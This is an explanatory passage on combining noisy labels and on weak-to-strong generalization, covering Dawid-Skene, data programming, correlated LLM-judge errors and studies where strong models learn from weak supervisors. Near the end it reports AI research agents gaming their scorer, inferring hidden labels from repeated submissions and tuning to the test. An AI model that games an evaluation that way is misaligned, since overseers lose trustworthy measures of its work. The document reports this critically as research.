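The model gives each labeller an error table. The entry $\theta_{jkl}$ is the probability that labeller $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. With only two possible answers, the table comes down to a sensitivity and a specificity. The model also includes $\pi_k$, the share of cases whose true answer is $k$. The calculation starts from a guess, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps until the numbers settle:

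1. Estimate the true answers from the error tables. If $y_{ij}$ is labeller $j$'s answer on case $i$, the probability that the true answer is $k$ is

$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}$$

2. Estimate the error tables from those probabilities, where $N$ is the number of cases:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_{ik}, \qquad \theta_{jkl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} q_{ik}}{\sum_i q_{ik}}$$

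Step 2 counts each probability as a fraction of a case. If the probabilities of "yes" add up to 200 over the whole dataset, and to 180 over the cases where labeller A said yes, then A's estimated sensitivity is 90%.

Suppose the procedure estimates sensitivity and specificity at 90% for A, 70% for B and 60% for C. On one case, A says yes while B and C say no. The chance of those three votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 if the true answer is yes, and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if it is no. When half of all cases are yes, the probability that this one is yes is 0.108 / 0.150 = 72%, so A's vote outweighs the other two. When only 20% of cases are yes, that probability falls to 0.0216 / 0.0552 = 39%, and the more likely answer is no.

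A developer can round these probabilities or keep them as soft labels. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* found that scoring models against soft labels often changed which model ranked first.

It may seem odd that votes alone can reveal who is accurate. The information comes from how often pairs of labellers agree. If labellers 1 and 2 are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, whatever the true answer, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share $a_{12}$ of cases, where

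$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

A and B therefore agree on 66% of cases, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. That makes three equations with three unknowns, and solving them recovers the accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%. The equations also have a second solution, in which the labellers are right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time and every label is reversed. To rule it out, the developer has to assume that the labellers are mostly better than chance.

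Small datasets make the estimates unstable. Pullin and colleagues note that the original procedure often estimates an error rate of exactly zero, which implies that an anaesthetist could never make a particular kind of mistake. Their version starts from a weak assumption that labellers are right about 60% of the time, which the data can override.

### Rules as labellers

A labeller can also be a *labelling function*, a few lines of code that vote for a label on some cases and abstain on the rest. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* gives the example of one that labels a medical note as showing an enlarged heart if the note contains "enlarged heart" or "enlarged cardiac silhouette", and otherwise abstains. A labelling function can also look up terms in a medical dictionary or pass on the output of an older model.

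*Data programming* is a method for combining such rules, and Snorkel is open-source software that implements it. The developer runs the rules on a large set of unlabelled cases. A label model then estimates each rule's accuracy from the rules' agreements and conflicts, much as Dawid and Skene did for anaesthetists. It uses these estimates to calculate how probable each label is for each case, and the developer trains a classifier with those probabilities as the labels.

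Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, tested this on medical images and brain recordings. Their rules used the doctors' written reports, but the final classifier used only the scan or recording, so it could work on new patients before anyone had written a report. One rule voted "abnormal" if the report contained a word beginning with "pneumo". That rule is wrong when a report says "no pneumothorax" (air around the lung), so other rules have to outvote it. Another rule relied on the tendency of reports on normal scans to be short.

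Clinicians wrote an average of 14 rules per task, which took less than eight hours. They tuned the rules on a few hundred hand-labelled cases. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on large sets that doctors had labelled by hand, and separately on a tenth of each set.

| Task | Hand labels in the full set | Result with rules instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, normal or abnormal | 50,000 | No significant difference from the full set |
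| Knee X-ray, normal or abnormal | 30,000 | Several points better than the full set |
| Head CT, bleeding or not | 4,000 | No significant difference from the full set |
| Brain recording, start of a seizure | 30,000 | No significant difference from 3,000 hand labels |

On average, the AUROC was 1.75 points (out of 100) below that of classifiers trained on the full sets and 10.25 points above that of classifiers trained on a tenth of the labels. Labelling 50,000 chest X-rays at the published reading time of 98 seconds each would take about 1,360 hours, so the time saved is large.

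On chest X-rays, the rules abstained on many reports, so Dunnmon and colleagues trained an extra text model to fill the gaps. With that model, weighting the rules' votes by their estimated accuracies, rather than just counting them, changed the final classifiers' scores by only about one point, so estimating accuracies was not the main reason for the success. Weighting seemed to help more on knee X-rays. For bleeding and seizures, doctors used such consistent wording that a majority vote of the rules was already accurate.

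The method also depended on a doctor having already read every scan and written down an opinion. Rules can extract that opinion with little effort, but they can't supply one where no expert has looked. If its assumptions hold, the theory behind data programming predicts that four times as many unlabelled scans will halve the estimation error. But more scans won't fix a mistake that doctors make consistently in their reports.

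### Labels taken from radiology reports

Many of the best-known chest X-ray collections got their labels from software that processed radiologists' reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR used rule-based software to search the reports for common findings, while the Spanish collection PadChest used neural networks. Such software can misread negation or hedged phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumonia". Most of it also labels a whole examination at once, so the front view can be labelled with a problem that only the side view shows. Models trained on these collections can learn to reproduce these mistakes.

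Newer language models can find some of these errors. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT*, used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from a public collection of chest CT scans for 18 abnormalities. The new labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time, leaving nearly 16,000 in dispute. Radiologists reviewed the disputed labels, but this review can't catch mistakes that appear in both sets of labels. On 100 reports that radiologists labelled by hand, a majority vote of several language models came closest to the radiologists' labels.

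Even a perfect reading of a report can differ from what the image shows. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels from people who looked at 650 chest X-rays with labels from people who read only the reports. After resolving their disagreements, the image readers marked fluid around the lungs in 136 cases, while the two report readers marked it in 92 and 93. One of the report readers found no statement about fluid either way in 455 reports, so a labelling rule has to cover reports that don't mention it. Labelling them "no fluid" is convenient but may be wrong, because radiologists may leave out a finding that is old, minor or irrelevant to the referring doctor's question.

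A model can still learn well when some of its training labels are wrong. Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images*, trained models on 10,604 tissue slides from patients tested for coeliac disease, lung cancer and colon cancer. They corrupted between 1% and 50% of the labels at random, and performance stayed about the same until about 10% were wrong. Labels that software extracted from pathology reports worked about as well as manual ones.

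The 10% figure is a poor guide when errors cluster. The software labelled 776 of one Italian hospital's colon slides as cancer, 10% fewer than the 865 in the manual labels. At a Dutch hospital, the shortfall was 3%. Random mistakes partly cancel out in training, but a model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern, such as those tied to how one hospital describes cancer.

### Why agreement can't expose a shared mistake

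The mathematics of combining labels relies on *conditional independence*, which means that among cases with the same true answer, one labeller's answer gives no information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the Dawid and Skene model, which it describes as a simplification that has proved very useful.

Suppose five labellers examine 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals and unanimously label 700 from each as "normal". All 700 are normal at the first hospital, but 50 of the 700 at the second show an early tumour that none of the labellers can recognise. If the votes on the other 300 X-rays are also the same, any method that uses only the votes, however sophisticated, will produce the same labels for both hospitals and miss the 50 tumours at the second.

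Rules written for the same purpose often miss the same cases. A bank might combine three rules that flag transfers just below a reporting threshold, many transfers in a day, and payments to unusual countries. All three will miss a launderer who sends ordinary-looking payments for fake invoices, and their agreement will make those payments look safe.

Shared mistakes also distort estimates of each labeller's accuracy. If C copies B in the earlier example, where A is right 90% of the time and B 70%, A agrees with each of them on 66% of cases, and B and C always agree. Solving the same equations then gives an accuracy of 100% for B and C and 66% for A. The calculation treats the agreement between B and C as evidence of accuracy, so it gives the least weight to A, the most accurate labeller.

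Knowing the true accuracies would help but wouldn't be enough. If 30% of cases are yes, and A says yes while B and C say no, the formula gives a 41% chance of yes when it counts B and C separately. But B and C are really one opinion, and counting them once gives 62%, which changes the label from no to yes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give examples of such reversals in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. They also prove that when hidden common factors influence the labellers, methods that assume independence can remain worse than the best possible method no matter how many labellers are added.

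Some models allow for the fact that hard cases produce more mistakes. In one called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, the chance that labeller $m$ is right on case $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i}}$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the labeller's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the case is. A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a case with an easiness of 1, and 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.1. This describes blurred images well. But as long as both numbers are positive, the chance never falls below 50%, so the formula doesn't fit a case that misleads most competent people.

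### Language models as labellers

Language models have made labels much cheaper. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which uses several models to check company accounts against international reporting standards, cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than online workers, at a thirtieth of the cost. But it warns that models with similar training data and designs violate the assumption that labellers make errors independently.

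Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how serious this is. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the correlation between the models' mistakes into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

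Here $k$ is the number of labellers and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine models count as 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number would count as only about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). If the models had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected with independent errors. The Dawid and Skene method did slightly worse than a plain vote, at 70.7%, probably because it treated agreement on shared errors as a sign of accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and using only the best model from each company didn't help either.

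Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. People share mistakes too. By a rougher estimate, ten people were worth four to six votes, depending on the dataset.

Kohli's panel included models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models might behave differently, but there is reason to doubt that their errors will be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

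*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it tested 15 newer models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions covering ten areas of law. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the votes didn't show which model was right.

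Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. That seems too strong, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average of 74.6%. A developer with no answer key can't tell which model is best, so voting is a reasonable choice. With a few hundred expert-answered questions, the developer can find a strong model and may do better by using it alone.

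*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares language models with human coders, also supports voting over picking one model blindly. The majority vote of several models agreed with individual people more than the average single model did. Voting removes the quirks of individual models but leaves the mistakes they share.

A developer can also ask one model the same question in several wordings and take a vote. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), this raised GPT-4o mini's consistency score from 0.71 with one wording to 0.95 with ten. The answers became more stable but, according to the study, not necessarily more correct.

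When every model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong, so that label is worth checking again. All 15 models missed five of the Colombian questions. Manrique and colleagues judged one of these ambiguous, another concerned a disputed doctrine about when the law begins to protect life, and a third depended on a document that the models had not received. A sixth question, which all but one model missed, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", an error that expert reviewers had not caught.

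### Using agreement more carefully

Some training methods treat agreement between labellers as a measure of reliability. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) used language models to label individual steps in arguments about how switching off one gene affects another. Three labelling functions asked a language model to judge a step, each with different background material. Others had a model continue the argument from that step several times and counted how often it reached the known final answer. The researchers treated a step's label as more reliable when the functions agreed on that step and on similar ones.

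Combining different kinds of evidence is a good idea, because a model that rates a wrong step as correct may still fail to reach the right answer from it. But the method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the reliability score equals the chance that a label is correct. If the functions share an error about the biology, the score will be too high on the steps where they are wrong.

When AI labellers agree, *JABER* (2026) instead allows that the label may be right or that the labellers may share a bias. It updates the probability of each explanation as new judgments arrive. This is a better way to treat agreement, but telling the explanations apart still requires some evidence that the bias doesn't affect.

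Developers can therefore gain more from adding a different source of evidence than from adding another similar labeller. By Kohli's formula, halving the correlation between nine models' errors would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Adding more models without reducing the correlation could never achieve this. For heart attack labels, a blood test, a later hospital admission and a rule that searches doctors' notes are likely to fail for different reasons, but three language models reading the same note may all miss whatever the doctor left out.

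Experts can also check a random sample of the cases on which every labeller agreed. If 9% of those labels are wrong, as in Kohli's test, experts who check 100 of them will find about nine mistakes. If they find none, the error rate is probably below 3%. The experts need better information than the labellers had, such as the scan instead of the report, or they may repeat the labellers' mistakes.

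## Can a strong model learn from a weaker model's labels and surpass it?

Combining labellers helps little when they all make the same mistakes. Another option is to accept imperfect labels and train a more capable model on them, hoping that it learns the task without learning all the mistakes. A hospital could try this if a small model had labelled a million scans and the hospital's specialists had time to check only a few hundred.

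Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could still train future AI systems that produce work people can't reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. In their experiments, a small model stood in for the people and a large model for the future system.

### The original experiment

The experiment has three steps:

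1. Train a small model on half of the cases, using their true labels, and have it label the other half. This model is the *weak supervisor*.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels alone. This model is the *strong student*.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score on test cases is the *strong ceiling*.

If the student scores higher than its supervisor, *weak-to-strong generalization* has occurred. Burns and colleagues measured how much of it occurred with the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

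$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right on 60% of test cases, the student on 70% and the ceiling model on 80%, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones, 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a negative value means it did worse.

The more accurate of two students can have the lower PGR. In a side experiment on photographs, AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, supervised two newer models. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of only 0.42.

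The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned a ten-million-fold range of training compute.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language: 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as science and ethics | Above 0.2 even with tiny supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | An extra "confidence" term in the training penalty, which raised PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap in size |
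| Chess: find the best first move in a puzzle | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to about 0.4 when the two models were close in size | A chain of models of increasing size, each labelling for the next |
| Reward modelling: predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Training the student first on the text of the conversations, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

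Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels nearly always outperformed the weaker model. This is surprising because plain training only pushes the strong model to match those labels. No method for improving on plain training worked in every setting. For example, using a chain of models helped a lot in chess, a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

The reward-modelling result was the weakest, but it is the most relevant to medicine and law, because comparing two chatbot answers resembles assessing a lawyer's advice more closely than answering a science question does. In chess, some large models trained on labels from very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no extra training.

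### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn what the supervisor was trying to do without copying its mistakes. For the language tasks they added a term to the penalty that supports the student's own answer when it differs from the weak label:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to case $x$ is yes, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, the penalty developers also use with soft labels, so the first term pulls the student towards the weak label. In the second term, $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own answer rounded to full confidence, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. This term pulls the student towards its own current answer.

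The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answers count relative to the weak labels. It starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student first learns the task from the weak labels.

The two terms together are equivalent to training on one blended label. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is rounded to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the blended label is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so training favours "yes" even though the supervisor leaned towards "no". With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the label is 0.825. The method can also entrench the student's mistakes, because the calculation is the same when the student is wrong.

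The threshold $t$ also has to suit the share of cases that are truly "yes". Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their tests because they had balanced the datasets. In a cancer screening programme, perhaps two people in 100 have the disease, and the developer would have to estimate that share first. Burns and colleagues suggest using the weak model's predictions for this, but a weak model that misses half of the cancers will also underestimate the share. Burns and colleagues got poor results from similar confidence terms when one answer was much more common than the other.

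### Why a student can drop its supervisor's mistakes

A large language model has already learned much from *pre-training*, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text, so the weak labels may only need to indicate which task to do. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this explanation on hundreds of saved versions of open language models from different stages of pre-training. Only the later versions surpassed their supervisors, and the transition was fairly sharp. In their mathematical model, the student improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias.

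The kind of mistakes in the weak labels matters as much as their number. Burns and colleagues showed this with science questions and several sets of weak labels. One set came from a supervisor that used only part of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. That student barely improved on its supervisor. The researchers made another set by flipping true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. The student trained on these was much more accurate than its labels.

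They then added random flips to the supervisor's labels. The student still performed about as well as the supervisor had before the flips, so it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones. If 20% of the labels on similar cases are wrong at random, the other 80% are still correct, and a student that can't memorise each case learns the majority answer.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) turns this into a formula for numerical predictions scored by squared error. Let $f$ be the true answer, $g$ the supervisor's prediction and $s$ the student's. Then

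$$E[(s-f)^2] \le E[(g-f)^2] - E[(s-g)^2]$$

The last term is the *misfit*, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and its training labels. The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, so being unable to fit some of its labels may make the student more accurate.

Suppose a small model rates how ill patients are from their scans. It rates patients over 65 one point too high and everyone else one point too low. It also rates scans from one machine two points too high and scans from another two points too low. If half the patients are over 65 and each machine scanned half of each age group, the small model's average squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. A student trained on these ratings can take age into account but can't tell the machines apart. It averages away the machine error and keeps the age error, so its misfit to the small model's ratings is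 4 and its own error is 1. A student that could recognise the machine from the texture of the image would learn both errors and do no better than the small model.

The formula holds only if the student chooses the best fit to the weak labels from a set of possible predictors that is convex, meaning it includes the average of any two of its members, and that contains the true answer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also relaxes the convexity condition by combining several students, which adds an error that shrinks as the number of students grows. Real neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, so the formula is better for explaining results than for predicting them.

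A student therefore inherits the errors that it can predict from the case itself. Label errors in medicine, finance and law often follow a pattern, so a student can learn many of them. A small model that learned to estimate medical need from bills underestimates how ill Black patients are, and a larger model can probably learn the same underestimate from the same records. If a small model has a low threshold for calling a lesion melanoma, the student can easily learn that threshold. The student is much less likely to learn an occasional mistake on an unusual image.

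Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, but they warn against expecting the same when people are the supervisors. Language models learn from human writing, so a future model may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. It has not been trained in this way to predict a small model's mistakes. The results may therefore be too optimistic about training on human labels.

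### When more weak labels make things worse

With unlimited weak labels and plain training, a capable enough student would eventually copy its supervisor perfectly, and PGR would fall to zero. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor. Its accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But finding the peak requires true labels, and stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gained only about 5 points. The confidence term reduced this overfitting to the weak labels.

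Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that in simple linear models, even a student with no more capacity than its teacher can surpass it, but in many cases only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. With too few labels, the student learns too little of the task, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise. They cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which extra labels from a teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage. In the linear models, however, a student with more capacity than its teacher sometimes benefits from more labels, so there is no fixed rule for when to stop adding them.

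Other limits don't depend on the number of labels. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analysed a statistical model in which a language model first infers what kind of task it faces and then answers. They compared plain training on weak labels with *refinement*, in which the strong model rewrites the weak labels before training on them. Both methods left an error that no amount of data removed. A third procedure reached the right answer in theory, but they describe it as idealised and possibly impractical. In their test on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' solutions.

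### Using only some of the weak labels

A developer can try to leave out any weak labels that do harm. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to estimate the chance that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

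In this test, the supervisor was GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and the student was a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training labels | Science | Reading comprehension | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's own score | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| All weak labels | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| All weak labels, with the confidence term | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
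| Selected weak labels | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| True labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Selection did best on all three tasks, though its performance gap recovered (PGR) was only 0.15 on reading comprehension and 0.35 on everyday reasoning. On reading comprehension, the confidence term made the student worse than its supervisor. With a better supervisor, selection reached a PGR of 0.41 to 0.71.

The student needs some true answers to learn which questions it can answer correctly. Lang and colleagues took these from a different dataset, and the skill carried over reasonably well between subjects. It might carry over less well to a field where the student is confidently wrong. For example, a model trained on many old medical guidelines may count a question as one it can answer correctly, even though doctors have since abandoned its answer.

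Another approach is to judge the labels using the supervisor's internal computations. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead uses the supervisor's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that its layers compute on the way to an answer. A small separate network takes the last of these lists and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

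They trained this network on a large multiple-choice exam with known answers and applied it to five other multiple-choice tests. In one case, the supervisor had 1 billion parameters and averaged 43.1% across the five tests. The student had 13 billion and averaged 73.8% before extra training. Training on unfiltered weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, filtered ones to 80.9%, and the same number of true labels to 81.2%. Filtered labels did about as well as true labels in five of eight pairs of models, significantly better in one and significantly worse in two.

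Uzunoğlu and colleagues report these results as "recovery", which starts from the untrained student instead of the supervisor:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student after weak labels} - \text{student before training}}{\text{student after true labels} - \text{student before training}}$$

For the 13-billion-parameter student, recovery was 96% with filtered labels and 12% with unfiltered ones. The corresponding PGRs are 0.99 and 0.83. The PGR for unfiltered labels is high because the student was already far better than its supervisor before training, when its PGR would have been 0.81. Recovery is more informative when the large model can already do much of the task, as many current models can. In such cases, a high PGR is hard to interpret without knowing how the student did before training.

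Filtering helped less in mathematics. Training on unfiltered answers from a supervisor that solved only 4% of competition problems raised a larger student's score from 18.9% to 26.0%. With filtered answers the student reached 26.6%, and with true answers it reached 27.4%.

The method needs true labels from a related task. It worked well between tests of the same format but much less well across formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A dermatology department could train the network on lesions with a tissue diagnosis and use it to filter labels for lesions that nobody removed. But doctors choose which lesions to remove, so the network would be trained least on the kind of lesion it had to judge. Filtering also tends to keep easier cases, which could leave the student with few examples of the borderline lesions that matter most.

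### An automated search for better methods

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic also gave the problem to AI agents, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student, which again had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

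One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, resembles the procedure that Dawid and Skene designed for anaesthetists. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of case, then combines each weak label with the large model's initial prediction to get a probability for each answer. The student trains on those probabilities, and its predictions are used to improve the error estimates for another round. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, drew partly on the large model's consistency.

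The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers then tried the method that had scored 0.78 on a larger scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They think the large model's initial judgments were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of eliciting them might help. The 0.97 result comes from one dataset and one pair of small models, so there is little reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

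The agents also found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. They could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some changed a single prediction and inferred its true label from whether the score rose or fell. Others tried many random starting points, kept whichever model scored best, and used it to train the next one. On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, or identified which model had written each solution and how often that model was right.

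The 0.97 is probably somewhat optimistic, because repeated scoring let the agents tune their methods to the test. Their success on two other datasets suggests that much of the improvement was real. But the search depended on a hidden answer key to score every attempt. A hospital without true diagnoses couldn't score its agents this way, and if it used a proxy instead, the agents would probably find ways to raise their scores without making the diagnoses more accurate.

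### Choosing a supervisor without true answers

A developer often has several possible supervisors, such as two small models or two groups of junior doctors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits, so choosing the more accurate supervisor, or weighting supervisors by accuracy, can be a mistake. In the example of the scans, the student dropped the supervisor's large machine error. A supervisor with half the total error, all of it related to age, would have been a worse teacher.

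They also show that unlabelled data may be unable to settle the choice. In their example each case has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each of which is +1 or −1 as if by the toss of a coin. The supervisors' predictions are

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$ from supervisor 1 and $-2u + z$ from supervisor 2. The true answer could be $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ (world A) or its negative, $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ (world B). A developer without true answers sees the same cases, supervisors' predictions and students in both worlds.

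The average squared errors follow from the formulas. In world A, for instance, the student of supervisor 1 is off by $1.5u + z - v$. The features are independent, so the student's average squared error is 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25.

| Average squared error | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

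The developer should choose supervisor 1 in world A and supervisor 2 in world B, but can't tell from the unlabelled data which world they are in. Training more students or collecting more cases wouldn't help.

The table also shows that surpassing the supervisor is the wrong goal. In world A, supervisor 2's student beats its supervisor by 3 points and supervisor 1's student falls 1 point short of its supervisor, yet supervisor 1's student is much better. A developer who chose the supervisor whose student improved on it most would choose the wrong one in both worlds.

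Here too, misfit doesn't predict how much a student improves on its supervisor. Each student differs from its supervisor only by $v$, so the misfit is 1 in every case, but the actual change ranges from 1 point worse to 3 points better. The formula fails because the true answer depends on $v$, which the student can't use, so a student that departs from its labels may be dropping either a mistake or part of the true answer.

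Blending the two supervisors' labels is a sensible hedge. Equal weights give the student an error of 2.25 in both worlds. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8, which give an error of 2 if the larger weight goes to the right supervisor and 3 if it goes to the wrong one. Li and Cai prove that, without true answers, no method of setting the weights can guarantee an error closer to the best in both worlds than equal weights give.

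### What a few clean labels add

*Clean labels* are labels produced by the best available procedure for a small set of cases. In Li and Cai's example, one perfectly accurate clean label is enough to tell world A from world B. If $u$ and $v$ are both +1, the true answer is 1.5 in world A and −1.5 in world B. Real labels are noisy and there are more than two possibilities, so a developer would need more of them, but perhaps not very many. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed to choose the weights depends on how many ways the candidate students can differ, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors, and doesn't grow with the size of the student. With three supervisors, there are at most two unknown quantities to estimate. Knowing exactly how the supervisors learned can reduce the number further.

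These guarantees apply to student models for which training on a blend of labels gives the same result as training on each set of labels separately and then blending the trained models. Retraining a whole neural network doesn't have this property, so the exact numbers don't apply to language models. The underlying problem still applies to them, because the same weak labels are always compatible with more than one set of true answers.

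Clean labels alone could also train a model. Li and Cai find that adding weak supervisors is worthwhile when clean labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and some blend of the supervisors already captures most of the true pattern. A hospital with 200 expert diagnoses and a reasonable small model probably meets both conditions, while one with 100,000 expert diagnoses may not need the small model.

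To compare student models on yes-or-no questions, a developer needs clean labels only for the cases where the students disagree. Suppose two students disagree on 100 of 1,000 scans, and experts label only those 100 and find that student A is right on 65 and student B on 35. Student A is then right on 30 more of the 1,000 scans, which makes it three percentage points more accurate. This comparison doesn't show how accurate either student is, since both may be wrong on many of the scans where they agree.

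### Tests in law and biology

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) tested the method on a legal task, in which a model decided whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. GPT-2 Medium, trained on labels from GPT-2 Small, did better than GPT-2 Small but worse than the same medium model trained on true labels.

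This is encouraging but very limited evidence about legal work. The task, judging relevance, is one of 162 in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests for language models, and is far simpler than deciding whether a contract clause is enforceable. Both models were tiny by current standards, and the student was only a few times larger than its supervisor.

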